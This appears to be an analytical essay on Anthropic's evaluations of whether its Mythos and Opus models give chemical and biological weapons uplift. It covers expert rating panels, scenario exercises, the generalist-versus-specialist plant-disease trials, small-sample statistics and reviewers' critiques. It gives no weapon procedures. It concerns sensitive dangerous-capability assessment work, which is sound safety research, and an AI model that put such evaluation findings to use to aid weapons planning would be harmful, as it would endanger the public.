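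Neither rule fits its threshold very well. Time saved for an expert is indirect evidence of how much a model would help someone with an undergraduate degree. A rating of 4 requires insights that few experts could provide, and a person who already has such insights may rarely give that rating. A model could replace most of a specialist's routine knowledge, making specialists much less necessary, yet every specialist on the panel might rate it 2 or 3.

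In Anthropic's trials, Mythos 5 received higher ratings in chemistry than in biology. Chemists rated it at or near specialist level, and occasionally close to world-leading expertise. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 appear to include ratings from only three chemists. Two said it was as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's score can greatly change the overall result. The biologists' median was still 2, and those who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5.

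### The "non-expert" exercises of 2026

Anthropic applies the term "non-expert" to people who would count as experts in almost any other study. In the June trial on new chemical agents, the "non-expert" control arm consisted of three chemists with doctorates, while seven others worked alone with Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the model gave the seven significant uplift over the control arm and that graders' ratings clustered at moderate, but it gave no scores. It is unclear whether "significant" refers to a statistical test.

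The June scenario exercise used five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a heavy user of language models. These teams resembled RAND's 2023 red teams and probably worked more like a real group than a lone biologist would. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. All five chose the same broad class of agent, and graders who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one.

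That convergence matters for anyone worried about new weapons. If a model steers separate teams to the same answer, the answer probably comes from the published literature, which defenders can also read. The convergence could also mean that the instructions favoured one class of agent, and a control arm would have shown whether they did.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its own STEM Fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent, with instructions similar to the experts'. The model did much of the design work, helping to choose a target and refine an approach. Unlike the earlier scenario graders, the fellows found that it challenged weak ideas. But graders rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory and operational parts, and the fellows needed their own subject knowledge to get useful answers from the model.

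None of these participants were novices in the sense used in Active Site's trial. The exercises show what scientists can do outside their own field, but they provide no evidence about the general public.

### Generalists and specialists on a plant disease

The closest test of whether AI can replace a specialist was an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, which Anthropic ran in June with six PhD-level biologists. Each worked with an expert in using language models, and the pairs had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on relevant subjects. The other three were microbiologists, and two of their teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

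Anthropic called this result the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test and suggested that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". Independent graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few for a precise conclusion. If generalists and specialists with AI were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance 20% of the time. That would fall to about 9% if specialists were half a standard deviation better, and about 3% if they were a full standard deviation better. The result is some evidence against a large specialist advantage among teams using Mythos 5, but hardly any evidence that generalists are better.

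Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. The graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The results were even less informative than in June, because even the strongest possible result for the specialists, taking both top places, would happen by chance one time in ten.

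Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though specialists were still slightly better at spotting technical details, and Anthropic agreed. For example, specialists noticed a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned.

"Overcome" implies that a gap existed before the model closed it. Let $S$ and $G$ be the average scores of specialists and generalists, with 0 for work without AI and 1 for work with it. The amount by which AI narrows the gap is

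$$L = (S_0 - G_0) - (S_1 - G_1)$$

The exercises measured only $S_1 - G_1$, the gap between specialists and generalists who had the model. Specialists surely know more about plant disease, so the gap without the model, $S_0 - G_0$, may have been large. But seven of nine participants in September said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. If they were right, both groups might have done badly in 16 hours without AI, and $S_0 - G_0$ might have been small. The model would then have raised both groups by about the same amount.

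A more useful comparison is between generalists who have AI for 16 hours and specialists who have no AI but as many weeks as they need. CB-2 is about whether a team can do without a specialist, and a real weapons programme wouldn't limit its specialist to two days. Graders could compare both kinds of plan and judge whether the generalists' work was as good as what a specialist produces with enough time, or only as good as what a specialist can produce in a hurry.

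The model may also have written so much of each plan that it mattered little who was using it. Both experts and generalists reported that Mythos 5.1 converged on the same design however they prompted it. Similar plans would explain why the graders couldn't tell the groups apart. They would also mean that AI had brought everyone to the same level, which could be above or below what a specialist would reach alone. People sometimes defer to a model's confident answers even when they know better, so the specialists may have done worse with it than they would have with more time and their own ideas.

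The AI experts on the teams could also have affected the result, and no biologist worked without one. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes considerable skill with both science and language models, and that performance falls quickly when users steer badly. A generalist working with an AI expert may do much better than one working alone, and the ten PhD-level biologists who used Mythos Preview worked alone. The result would be no less relevant to a well-funded group, which could hire an AI expert more easily than a leading virologist.

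In November, similar exercises with Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on one about rare-earth elements. According to the passages of its system card that Mowshowitz quotes, a team of specialists in viruses that infect bacteria wrote the best report overall. This is consistent with specialists still having an advantage, but one team's result can't establish that. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

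The graders estimated that the Mythos 5.2 submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures are far below the average of 72.5 days that graders gave for the June plant exercise, even though Mythos 5.2 is stronger than Mythos 5. Estimates of time saved evidently depend heavily on the task and the graders, so they can be used to compare models only if both stay the same.

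### Who gets more from the model

Anthropic has reported two expert observations that seem to contradict each other. Several reviewers of Mythos Preview independently said that it helped most where the user knew least. Two months later, chemists testing Mythos 5 found that it provided more capability to users with more expertise.

Non-specialists can gain more from a model even though specialists produce better work with it. Suppose graders score plans out of 10. With the model, a microbiologist planning something outside her field might go from 1 to 5, a gain of four points, while a specialist goes from 7 to 9, a gain of two. For the barrier-lowering hypothesis, the important question is whether a plan that scores 5 is good enough to succeed, and for the ceiling-raising hypothesis it is what the rise from 7 to 9 makes possible.

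There is a less comfortable explanation. One of the Mythos Preview reviewers warned that the model may only seem most helpful in unfamiliar fields because people don't recognise its errors there. The gain that a person perceives is then

$$\text{perceived gain} = Y(1) - Y(0) + u$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the real quality of her work with and without the model, and $u$ is the credit she gives the model for mistakes she hasn't noticed. A specialist who catches most mistakes has a small $u$. Someone outside her field could have a large one, and she would report a big gain even if the model had barely helped.

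Anthropic's other evidence gives some support to the warning. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model almost never invented a reference, which is an improvement, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found, so a generalist might check that the paper exists without realising that it doesn't support the claim.

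PhD-level biologists also submitted virus protocols with four or more critical failures, presumably without knowing it. Participants' own opinions about uplift are therefore least reliable for the people CB-2 describes, which is a strong reason to prefer independent grading. In Meta's hacking trial, too, participants' opinions of the model had almost no relation to how much it sped them up.

Independent grading helps only if the graders can spot the errors. In the plant exercise, generalists did well when experts graded their work on paper. Either the model made few serious mistakes, or the graders missed some that would have become obvious in a greenhouse. Anthropic concedes that it can't test in the laboratory whether the biological designs from its tests would work.

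If users with more knowledge get better work from models because they catch errors, their advantage should shrink as models make fewer errors. The advantage may last longer if it comes from asking better questions, since a model can't easily identify what a user has failed to ask. The fellows' experience with Mythos 5.1 suggests that the questions users ask still matter.

### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

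Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 mainly because reviewers described weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement. Those reviewers had used an earlier, helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in it. Anthropic had seen similar weaknesses in the final model but said the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

Outside reviewers agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but they thought the decision depended far too much on the subjective opinions of a small panel, possibly fewer than ten experts. They recommended recruiting more experts. They also worried that such slow, labour-intensive tests would become impractical as models improved faster.

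The reviewers suspected that one automated test, a challenge to design RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. Human participants spent two to three hours on it, while the model was limited to two hours and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times as many resources, measured at market prices.

Anthropic's data give this suspicion some support. In a longer version of the test, the models had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and access to eight earlier attempts with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But it received the earlier attempts and the larger budget together, so the test can't show how much the larger budget alone would have raised its score. Anthropic also doesn't compare the longer version with the human results, because people never had earlier attempts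 to learn from.

The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although outsiders had examined other risks, such as the model acting on its own. They suggested letting a third party see the unpublished data and ask questions, much as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Independent review would be especially useful here because the crucial evidence is a set of expert opinions that the public can't read in full.

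According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's tests for CB-2 have "drifted over time from formal tests to what are largely vibe checks" because models passed the formal tests. The human trials fit this description. For Opus 4, Anthropic published numerical limits, though one was unreachable. For the virus protocols, it set a threshold for the number of critical failures. For the plant-disease exercises, it describes no result that would have counted as crossing the threshold, so a win by generalists in June could be the strongest evidence for CB-2 while the decision still depended on Anthropic's overall judgement.

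This approach has a reasonable defence, and adding a control arm would be compatible with it. A fixed limit on a narrow test can make a company ignore everything the test leaves out, and in Anthropic's experience, models do better on well-defined tasks than in real work. Small exercises can also reveal how a model fails, which a single score wouldn't. Anthropic already pays for graders, specialists and PhD-level generalists, and having a few more specialists and generalists work without AI would show whether the gap that its model supposedly closed had existed.

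Anthropic reached the same decision about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.
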